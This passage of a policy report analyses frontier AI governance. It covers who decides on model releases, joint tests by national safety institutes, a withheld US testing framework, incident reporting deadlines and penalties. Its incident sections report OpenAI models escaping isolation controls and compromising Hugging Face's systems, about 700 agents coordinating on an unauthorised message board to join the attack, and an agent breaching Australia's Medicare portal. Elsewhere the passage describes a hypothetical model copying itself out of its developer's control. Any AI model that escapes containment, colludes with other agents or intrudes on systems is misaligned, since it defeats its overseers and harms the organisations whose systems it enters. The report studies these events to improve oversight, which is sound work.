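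In an invented example, three airlines hold 10, 4 and 1 of an airport's 15 equally valuable slots. Under unanimity, no airline will accept fewer slots than it expects to have if the talks fail. One airline can gain slots only if another loses them, so the only possible agreement is the fallback allocation itself. That is 10, 4 and 1 if the fallback keeps the existing allocation, or 5 each if it divides the slots equally. The largest airline therefore gets twice as many slots under the first fallback, even though the voting rule is the same.

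People bargain less mechanically. In the laboratory, Plott found strong pressure towards equal shares, and participants struggled to keep a large allocation unless the fallback protected it. Airlines that should have grown on economic grounds did not, and inefficient ones that should have left the airport stayed.

Plott acknowledges that the experiments were a demonstration. Specialists already had little doubt about the result because of theory and earlier experiments, but the officials and airlines had no reason to trust game theory and needed to see it work. The experiments therefore confirm a prediction under conditions chosen to suit it. Their subjects were also dividing up slots, which is a different problem from judging a danger. The real committees had begun to deadlock by 1982, and a market in slots replaced them in 1986.

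The same logic applies to a developer and an outside tester. Suppose releasing a model is worth $100 million to the developer, and the tester asks for an additional safeguard costing $30 million.

| If they do not agree | Developer's return if it refuses | Developer's return if it accepts | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model without the safeguard | $100 million | $70 million | Refuse |
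| The model stays unreleased | $0 | $70 million | Accept |
| An arbiter decides, and orders the safeguard half the time | $85 million on average | $70 million | Refuse and go to the arbiter |

The developer would also accept in the third case if arbitration caused a delay that cost it more than $15 million. The second fallback gives the tester the most power, because the developer would agree to any demand costing less than $100 million, even a useless one.

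### Who decides inside the developers

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment in a risk report is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The company's experts draft the report every three to six months and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two officials. The natural reading is that both must approve, so either can stop a release. But the officer is a member of staff, whom a chief executive can usually bypass or replace.

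The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But both must explicitly approve the risk report if a "marginal risk" argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Since the policy requires both approvals, it appears that Anthropic does not go ahead without them.

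This is a lack-of-agreement rule that favours caution, but it has two weak points. First, the policy does not assign anyone outside management to judge whether the argument played a major or minor role. Second, a risk report covers models that are already public as well as some internal ones, and the policy does not specify what would happen to a released model if the trust rejected a report covering that model.

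Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. If the group and leadership disagree, leadership's view therefore prevails unless the board steps in.

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI end leadership's ability to override the advisers. This would turn the advisers' recommendation into a veto. The advisers also work for OpenAI and may share its wish to release a product, so the change would not bring in an outside view. The advisers would also need a rule for settling their own disagreements. If they could act only by consensus, for example, a split would leave OpenAI with no recommendation, and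 someone would still have to decide.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework left the approval of plans for dangerous models to the appropriate corporate governance bodies and named several internal councils as examples. The list does not establish which council decides in a particular case, or which one prevails if two disagree.

### When an outside tester objects

None of these procedures gives an outside tester a vote. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a risk report, and hopes that their judgement will "carry significant weight" with the public and its own staff. The reviewers can therefore criticise the company publicly, but they cannot block its decision. They may finish too late to influence it, because Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. The company is working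 towards having the review finished before those two bodies consider the report, and may later require this.

OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 that places outside assessors inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the first four are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The pilot's protocols cover dispute resolution, which the August 2024 government agreements, as announced, did not. Still, a procedure for settling disputes over access or publication would not by itself give assessors a say in release decisions.

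If the default condition for aggregation holds, the developer will release the model on its own judgement when a tester objects. There appears to be no public case of a government institute formally objecting to a release, so this prediction has not been tested directly. The companies' procedures support it, since each ends with a decision inside the company. The history of Astra also fits, because OpenAI itself judged both the danger and the safeguards.

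But the prediction is too strong in one respect, because a developer that acts on its own judgement may decide to wait, as OpenAI did when it slowed work on Astra in August. The default determines only who decides. At Anthropic, the fallback in marginal risk cases appears to be no release.

Governments can also intervene using powers outside testing agreements. The US export control directive of June 2026 did not require Anthropic's consent, and a developer that ignored an objection from the American testing centre might face a similar order. The slot committees similarly bargained for ten years without being able to predict what the FAA would decide if they failed to agree. Plott's account suggests that the parties' beliefs about the fallback affect their bargaining even when no rule specifies it. An objection is therefore likely to carry more weight when the developer thinks the government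 is willing to act, and less when the government wants the model on the market.

### The network of safety institutes

An institute that objected to a release might have more influence if other governments backed it. The institutes could provide that backing through their existing network, but they use it to agree on testing methods.

The network dates its founding to its first meeting, in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France takes part through both its own institute and the EU. China is not a member, although Chinese companies make the best models whose weights anyone can download.

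### Three joint tests

The members' three joint tests of models show how hard it is for several testers to produce one answer, even when they agree on what to measure.

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public benchmarks of school mathematics, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and questions in fourteen languages, all of which had little to do with danger. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores below. The reading score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it found.

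| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (first result 89.9%) | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The gap in mathematics arose largely because the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software to extract the final number from each answer. After they shared their code and logs and corrected the problem, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

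The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it only basic instructions. Both approaches are valid, because a tester may want to know either how a model performs in ordinary use or how well it can perform with help. But if a framework required safeguards at a score of 80%, only the American result would have reached that threshold. A majority vote of the three institutes would not have required safeguards, but a rule letting any one institute trigger them would have. Better methods can narrow such gaps, but as long as testers have different purposes, someone also has to decide whose result counts.

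Only the American institute ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The institute wrote its worked examples in English for every language, which may explain part of the difference.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also names five Australian research groups that contributed, including two university and government laboratories. The United States, which helped lead the first exercise, is not listed as a participant in the second or third.

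The third exercise moved from conversation to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The participants kept the models anonymous. Two other models judged whether the agents behaved safely, and people who spoke each language checked those judgements.

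Even in their best languages, the two models tested as agents behaved safely on only about 57% and 35% of tasks, whereas the best rates in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks reached about 99%. The exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The agents were slightly safer in English than in other languages overall, but not for every model or type of risk. The judging models disagreed with the human checkers in 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the checkers in most languages.

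The British institute led the part on hacking, in which it, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two public sets of hacking challenges. Other members helped to analyse the records. All three testers started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have underestimated what the models could do, and a safety institute that missed such faults could declare a capable model harmless.

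### What the members decide together

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed the network's new name and the United Kingdom's role as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the coordinator helps shape the members' work on measurement. This is a convening role, and the announcement mentions no power to break a tie or bind another member.

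UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the principles the members agreed on at San Diego. Evaluators should set a clear objective before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check their results for faults, and report how uncertain the results are. These principles are modest, but the joint tests had shown that even experienced institutes could get different answers when they left such details open.

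The participants could not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, so they published this as an open question. Until it is settled, every evaluator can keep using its own format. The default for aggregation applies here too, but it does little harm, because two report formats are easier for a reader to handle than a dangerous model that one country has cleared and another has not.

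In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks that suit an objective, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability, keep records, and trace errors. Three institutes published separate papers on open questions. Singapore's was about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, Canada's about what evaluators should share, and France's about what to test first when money and time are short.

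The network's members decide jointly on principles, guidance and the design of shared tests. Each member makes its own agreements with developers and decides which models to test and whether to join an exercise. Each government also keeps any legal power it has over a model's release. None of the published accounts describes a voting rule, and the network can manage without one on these subjects because a member that disagrees can do something else.

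That would change if the network tried to issue a joint warning about a model. If all ten members had to agree, warnings would be rare and slow, and the government of the developer's home country could block them. If any member could issue one in the network's name, the others might disown it. The members would need a voting rule and a fallback for when they can't agree, such as letting those who support the warning publish it under their own names.

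### When prevention has failed

Release decisions and joint tests are both meant to happen before any harm occurs. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' frameworks have concentrated on prevention and neglected how companies, governments and others would respond together if it failed. In a crisis, they would have to discuss their plans for the first time, and quickly.

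Some emergencies would also not fit neatly into existing categories. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. In another, a cyberattack disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. A framework that treats hacking and biological weapons as separate risks may have no trigger for the combination.

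Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in preparing for such events because a company that slows down or keeps an emergency team on standby bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A detailed plan also limits a company's freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors later.

Other fields have standing arrangements for this purpose. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue over terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of each kind of critical infrastructure.

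Mengesha proposes an equivalent for AI called a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each, specifying the event that triggers action, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and run exercises. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger occurred could forfeit a bond.

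OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tests the argument. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full risk when they escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its own research, and months later it was still calling for better incident response and for collective action among developers. This fits Mengesha's claim that no joint arrangement was ready.

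The incident is weaker evidence that the lack of a joint plan made matters worse. Only two organisations were directly involved, and each could repair its own systems. The case for a joint plan would be stronger if a stolen model were running on several cloud companies' computers in different countries, because one company acting alone might only cause the model to move to another company's machines.

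Mengesha's description of the policies is also slightly out of date. OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards includes incident response and disclosure, and the Paris Call's signers have promised to share warnings of serious incidents. Preparation may therefore have improved, but the gap in joint response remains, because a company's internal plan covers only its own actions and sharing a warning does not settle who should act on it.

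The proposed remedy has less support than the diagnosis. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when participants did not know how much damage would trigger a catastrophe. With a registry, organisations would know each other's plans but still not know where the danger began. Mengesha also concedes that organisations might file impressive plans they could not or would not carry out, and that everyone might mistake a full registry for readiness. The defence is that even a few willing participants would learn something from one another's plans, which is reasonable if the registry stays cheap to run.

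In IAD terms, the registry would consist mainly of information rules, with some payoff rules to encourage honest filing. It would have no aggregation rule for the emergency itself. Suppose a developer plans to shut down a compromised model at once, while a hospital is counting on having a day to move its patients' records to another system. The registry could reveal the conflict in advance, and the two might then settle it themselves. If they did not, the developer, which controls the model, could still shut it down unless someone else had the authority to order a delay.

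## What must be disclosed, to whom and when: information rules

A registry like Mengesha's would help only if organisations filed accurate plans on time and the right people could read them. Information rules set such requirements. In Ostrom's account, they determine which channels participants may use, what participants must, may or must not communicate, and the frequency, accuracy and form of that communication.

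### The channels

The table gives this report's own coding of the main channels. "Permitted" means that an agreement or order provides for the exchange but does not require it. "Unregulated" means that no published rule covers it.

| From | To | Status | Content and timing | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public | Required in California | Safety framework; a report by the day of each frontier release | The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
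| Developer | State authority | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 72 hours | No routine check |
| Developer | Government tester | Permitted | Access to models, often before release | The tester runs its own tests |
| Developer | Rival developers | Permitted | Threats and vulnerabilities; no published deadline | None published |
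| Developer | Private evaluator | Permitted | Whatever the two agree | The evaluator's own tests |
| Government tester | Developer | Permitted | Findings, when the tester chooses | The developer can repeat a test if it knows the method |
| US government tester | Public | Forbidden in practice since June 2026, according to press reports | Reports on models | Outside experts can check only what the tester publishes |
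| Private evaluator | Public | Depends on the contract | Findings, often after the developer has seen them | Other evaluators, if they get access |
| Private evaluator | Government tester | Unregulated | None specified | None |

All compulsory disclosures go from the developer to a state authority or the public. In California and New York, a developer could therefore meet every disclosure duty without any outside tester examining its model.

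### System cards and risk reports

A system card, or model card, is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, the tests it ran and the dangers it found. Until 2026 American developers published these cards by custom or under voluntary promises, and some came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card because it did not consider the model a frontier model, according to TechCrunch (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

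A model card published after release can still help researchers, but outsiders can't question the tests until people are already using the model. California's Senate Bill 53 addresses this by requiring developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain what kind of detail they removed and why.

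OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier. Under the law, a developer can no longer avoid the duty just by making that judgment, because a computation threshold determines whether a model is at the frontier. But usually only the developer can accurately calculate how much computation a model used.

A system card records what the developer knew at release. Anthropic's periodic risk reports can include what the company has learned since. They also go to outside reviewers, whereas a developer may publish a system card without outside review.

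A rule that makes developers list the tests they ran would make silence about the results much more revealing, even if the results themselves stayed private. Some economists argue for leaving disclosure to the developer because, if everyone knows that a model has been tested, people will take silence as a sign of bad results, so every developer with decent results will publish. This works only if outsiders know that the test took place. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and that developers test half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones. The developers of the 40 safe models that were tested publish their results. The other 60 models include all 20 dangerous ones, so an outsider can infer only a one-in-three chance of danger from silence, whereas danger would be certain if every model had been tested.

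### What developers tell one another

Developers learn things that a government tester may not, such as how a criminal group recently got round a safeguard. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats from people who misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. A company that learns of an attack from a rival can prepare before the attacker targets its own models.

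The public knows what kinds of information the agreement covers, but little about how members use it. The announcement set no deadline for warnings and gave outsiders no way to tell whether a member had withheld one. Companies outside the association have no right to the warnings, although an attacker could easily turn to their models next. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers too.

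In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it had expected to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

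A rival is an unusually well-qualified checker because it has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But each company knew the other was writing about its models at the same time, which may have encouraged politeness. The exercise was a voluntary pilot on public models, so it could not have stopped a dangerous release. Doing the same with unreleased models would be more useful for safety but would also show a competitor what was coming.

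### The unpublished American framework

Since August 2026 the United States has had a framework for testing advanced AI models before release, but the government has not published it. The framework stems from *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model as a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, they also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

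The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", which could be some time before public release, though news reports generally describe the period simply as up to 30 days before a model's release. The order sets no minimum, so two days of access would fit its wording. The access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. In IAD terms, the order permits developers to inform the government, restricts what the government may pass on, and does not require anyone to inform the public.

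Officials announced on 3 August that they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, and observers expected to see the text. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

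The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). A smaller developer could therefore be training a model without knowing whether the government would want to test it.

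The table sets out what the public can learn about the framework.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What does the government test? | Hacking ability |
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold |
| How long does the government have? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Which companies take part? | No official list |
| Who can become a trusted partner? | No published criteria |
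| What happens if a test finds a serious danger? | No published rule |
| Which law authorises the framework? | The government has not named one |

The answer on testing is based on the order and Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. If that answer is complete, the framework would not cover biological weapons or a model that deceives its developer, though CAISI may test for those under its separate agreements.

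Pressure to publish the framework grew quickly. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone obtain government records unless an exemption applies. On 9 September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. In the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they welcomed the government's efforts on AI but insisted that a framework for reviewing frontier systems "must be public". The White House had still not released the text a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

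### The refusal to produce documents

As part of the lawsuit, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September to the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the documents that identify trusted partners, and the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse, created under the same order, through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws and fix them.

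On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, which summarises the government's letter and its index of the withheld records.

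| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

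Even this list shows that the framework is seven pages long, which is too short for detailed procedures for every kind of model, so any such procedures must be in other papers. No record in the index is described as terms for GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies have no such document in their files or the search missed it.

The messages are better evidence of the rules-in-use than the framework would be. They identify the trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before release, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The first message also dates from the period when the government was restoring selected organisations' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the June export directive. Officials may therefore have written down a practice that began as an emergency measure.

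The national security exemption applies only to classified records, which is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The claim of internal deliberation is also open to doubt, since the framework was finished and the government had gone through it with companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

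The secrecy may also have affected Britain. When the White House asked developers in September to let American testers go first, British officials could not look up whether this followed from the framework or was a new demand. The order partly supports the first explanation, since it puts the government's access before that of "other trusted partners". But Axios had reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. If the answer had been published, the UK institute would have known whether it could qualify before Anthropic withheld a model.

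### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had published some of its own findings until 2026. Unnamed sources told Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, 9 June 2026). The claim has circulated widely, for instance in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, but it goes back to Ramkumar's article, which the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office also cites.

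No published instruction confirms this, but later events are consistent with it. In November, three months after the framework's deadline, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. If the Journal's sources were right, the administration ordered the halt, and the later loss of directors and staff did not cause it. A pause also needs a date or condition for ending. "While the order is implemented" is a poor condition, because agencies can keep implementing an order for as long as it stands.

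In the letter, the senator praises CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones and for publishing research on security vulnerabilities. Security is a weaker reason to withhold this kind of work, since anyone can download and test many Chinese models. A report could still reveal something about the government's methods, but CAISI could leave out those details.

Information about the agreements has also become harder to find. The Commerce Department's page on its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from its website, and the address later redirected to CAISI's site, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The department did not immediately explain why. The deletion alone is weak evidence of a policy of secrecy, because a routine website change could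 also have removed the page.

### Reporting an incident

California gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit will be 72 hours when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers probably won't know all the facts that early, but a short first notice can still let other people protect themselves, and a fuller report can follow.

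In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

At least 63 days passed between the breach and the news, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. That is more than four times California's limit and 21 times New York's. But the American deadlines would probably not have helped Australia, for three reasons. New York's law was not yet in force. Both laws require reports to state authorities, which have no general duty to alert a foreign government. And the deadlines run from when a developer learns of an incident, so an agent's breach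 can go unreported for as long as the developer doesn't notice it.

California's definition of an incident is an even larger obstacle. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A data breach with minor effects would usually fall outside this definition, so halving the state's reporting deadline would not make a case like this one any more likely to be reported.

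OpenAI handled its breach of Hugging Face in July very differently. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes a 37-page technical report that the company published on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, faster than most government inquiries would have. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and how some 700 of them had joined the attack.

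In the same summer, the company was open about one breach and slow to tell a government about another. Without a rule, whether the victim finds out depends on what the developer notices and chooses to do. A better information rule would require a developer to notify any organisation whose systems its model had entered without permission, whatever the size of the harm. The organisation could then check its own records and fix the security weakness, which an official in Sacramento or Albany could not do for it. The Paris Call's promise to share warnings has no deadline.

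California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries once a year. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but annual summaries are too infrequent to warn people about a failure that is still spreading.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The government has a serious case for keeping parts of its testing secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities the tests did not cover. A public list of trusted partners would show which organisations had a powerful hacking tool before everyone else, and reveal some of the developers' customers. Details of a software flaw are dangerous until somebody fixes it.

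These reasons apply to test questions, thresholds, names and unfixed flaws. They apply much less to procedure, such as how a developer asks for a decision, how long the government has to make it, or what the developer can do if it disagrees. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It did ask for the partners' names, and that request is harder to justify on security grounds than its request for the criteria used to choose them. The government said it could not separate out and release any part of the 60 pages.

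Withholding the procedure makes it harder for people to make models safer. After the Hugging Face breach, outside evaluators could not find out whether the government tested for that kind of failure, so they might repeat its work or leave a gap they assumed it had filled. Companies could not tell whether their new safeguards would satisfy the framework or conflict with it. These examples come from a party to a lawsuit, and the complaint does not identify an evaluation that went wrong because of the secrecy. The risk is still plausible, particularly for a test that covers only hacking.

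Secrecy also makes the government's mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch an error. If the NSA wrongly judged a model to be below the threshold, the developer would have little reason to complain, and nobody else would know a judgement had been made.

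The federation's proposal would keep the benchmarks secret but have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess them. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would separately publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does, so that a small hospital network or the maintainer of widely used free software could see whether it qualified.

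The Canadian safety institute's paper for the international network argues for a similar principle for evaluators in general: openness with selective disclosure, which would let them withhold a dangerous detail without suppressing the whole report. For the American framework, that could mean publishing the seven-page document with a few lines blacked out, and releasing a summary of each evaluation once the developer had fixed the flaws found in it.

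Under selective disclosure, someone must still decide what is too dangerous to publish, and an agency can withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it sensitive. The research centres would be a partial safeguard because they could see the full results. But they depend on the Defense Department for most of their work, and under the federation's plan the agencies would still make the final decision. A centre that disagreed with the NSA would need an explicit right to tell Congress, since its security obligations would prevent it from telling the public.

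## What compliance earns and a breach costs: payoff rules

The research centres would hesitate to displease the Defense Department because it pays for most of their work. Payoff rules are designed to create such incentives through rewards and penalties. Without a payoff rule, the default condition is that a developer that breaks a safety promise keeps the revenue from the model it released.

Most of the voluntary arrangements keep this default. The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call set no penalty for a breach, and press accounts of the White House accord mention none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A deadline makes a missed promise easier to notice, but no fine has been announced for companies that miss this one.

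### What stands in for a penalty

Companies may still keep their promises to protect their reputations. In October 2026, after a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked, safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to change it. But rewriting a draft takes little effort, and criticism has had less effect where more money was at stake. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

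Customers and investors can encourage or discourage compliance. A hospital may prefer a careful supplier, but Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers. It may also lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power behind its next model. Staff can penalize a company by leaving, and several prominent researchers have resigned from leading developers over safety. Thomas takes the resignations as a sign that competition is still the stronger force.

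Governments are also customers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes that American agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would be a real payoff rule, because officials would have a duty to withhold government business. Its effect on a developer would depend on how much the developer sells to the government.

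Fear of regulation may be the strongest substitute. In June 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, which ARI describes as licensing in all but name. A blocked release can cost a developer far more than a fine. But such a threat works best when companies know what conduct will avoid it, and no published rule specified that conduct. For this reason, ARI wants penalties that do not depend on "political whims."

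### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. Applied to a developer, his reasoning means that a breach does not pay when

*p* × *F* + *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach and imposes the penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, *L* is the expected value of other losses, such as losing customers and staff, and *G* is the gain from the breach.

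Suppose a developer can gain $100 million by releasing a model 30 days before finishing the tests it promised, but expects to lose $20 million in business and goodwill as a result. The expected penalty must then exceed $80 million to make early release unprofitable. The table uses these invented figures to show how likely detection must be for each of four kinds of penalty to meet that threshold.

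| Penalty | Total | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | Cannot deter |
| $10 million a day for 30 days | $300 million | More than 27% |
| 3% of annual turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | More than 13% |

The $1 million fine cannot deter this developer even if detection is certain. The developer would pay the fine, lose $20 million of other business, and still be $79 million better off than if it had waited.

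The same fine can deter a breach that gains the company less. If a company saves $200,000 by skipping a required report, a $1 million fine deters it whenever the chance of detection is above 20%, even with no other losses. Small fines therefore suit duties to publish and report, which cost little to meet, but are poorly suited to enforcing a duty to delay a profitable model.

A small fine can also matter more than its amount suggests, because a company that a court finds to have broken the law may lose contracts it would have kept if only a critic had accused it. If the finding raised the developer's other losses from $20 million to $100 million, compliance would be cheaper than a breach even with a fine of only $1 million.

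Very large penalties have a different limit, since a company cannot pay more than it has. Thomas points out that developers will therefore discount their liability for a catastrophe. A developer worth $50 billion whose model caused $500 billion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. Courts could instead award punitive damages for near misses, when the company can still pay, but lawmakers would first have to define a near miss for a technology that keeps changing.

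### Agreements with and without fines

The condition assumes that people decide by cold calculation. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner used laboratory experiments, published in 1992 as *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, to test how people actually behave. Groups of eight students repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared resource. The shared resource paid well at first, but its return per token fell as the group invested more. Each student had a reason to invest more than was good for the group, much as each crew in a crowded fishery has a reason to overfish.

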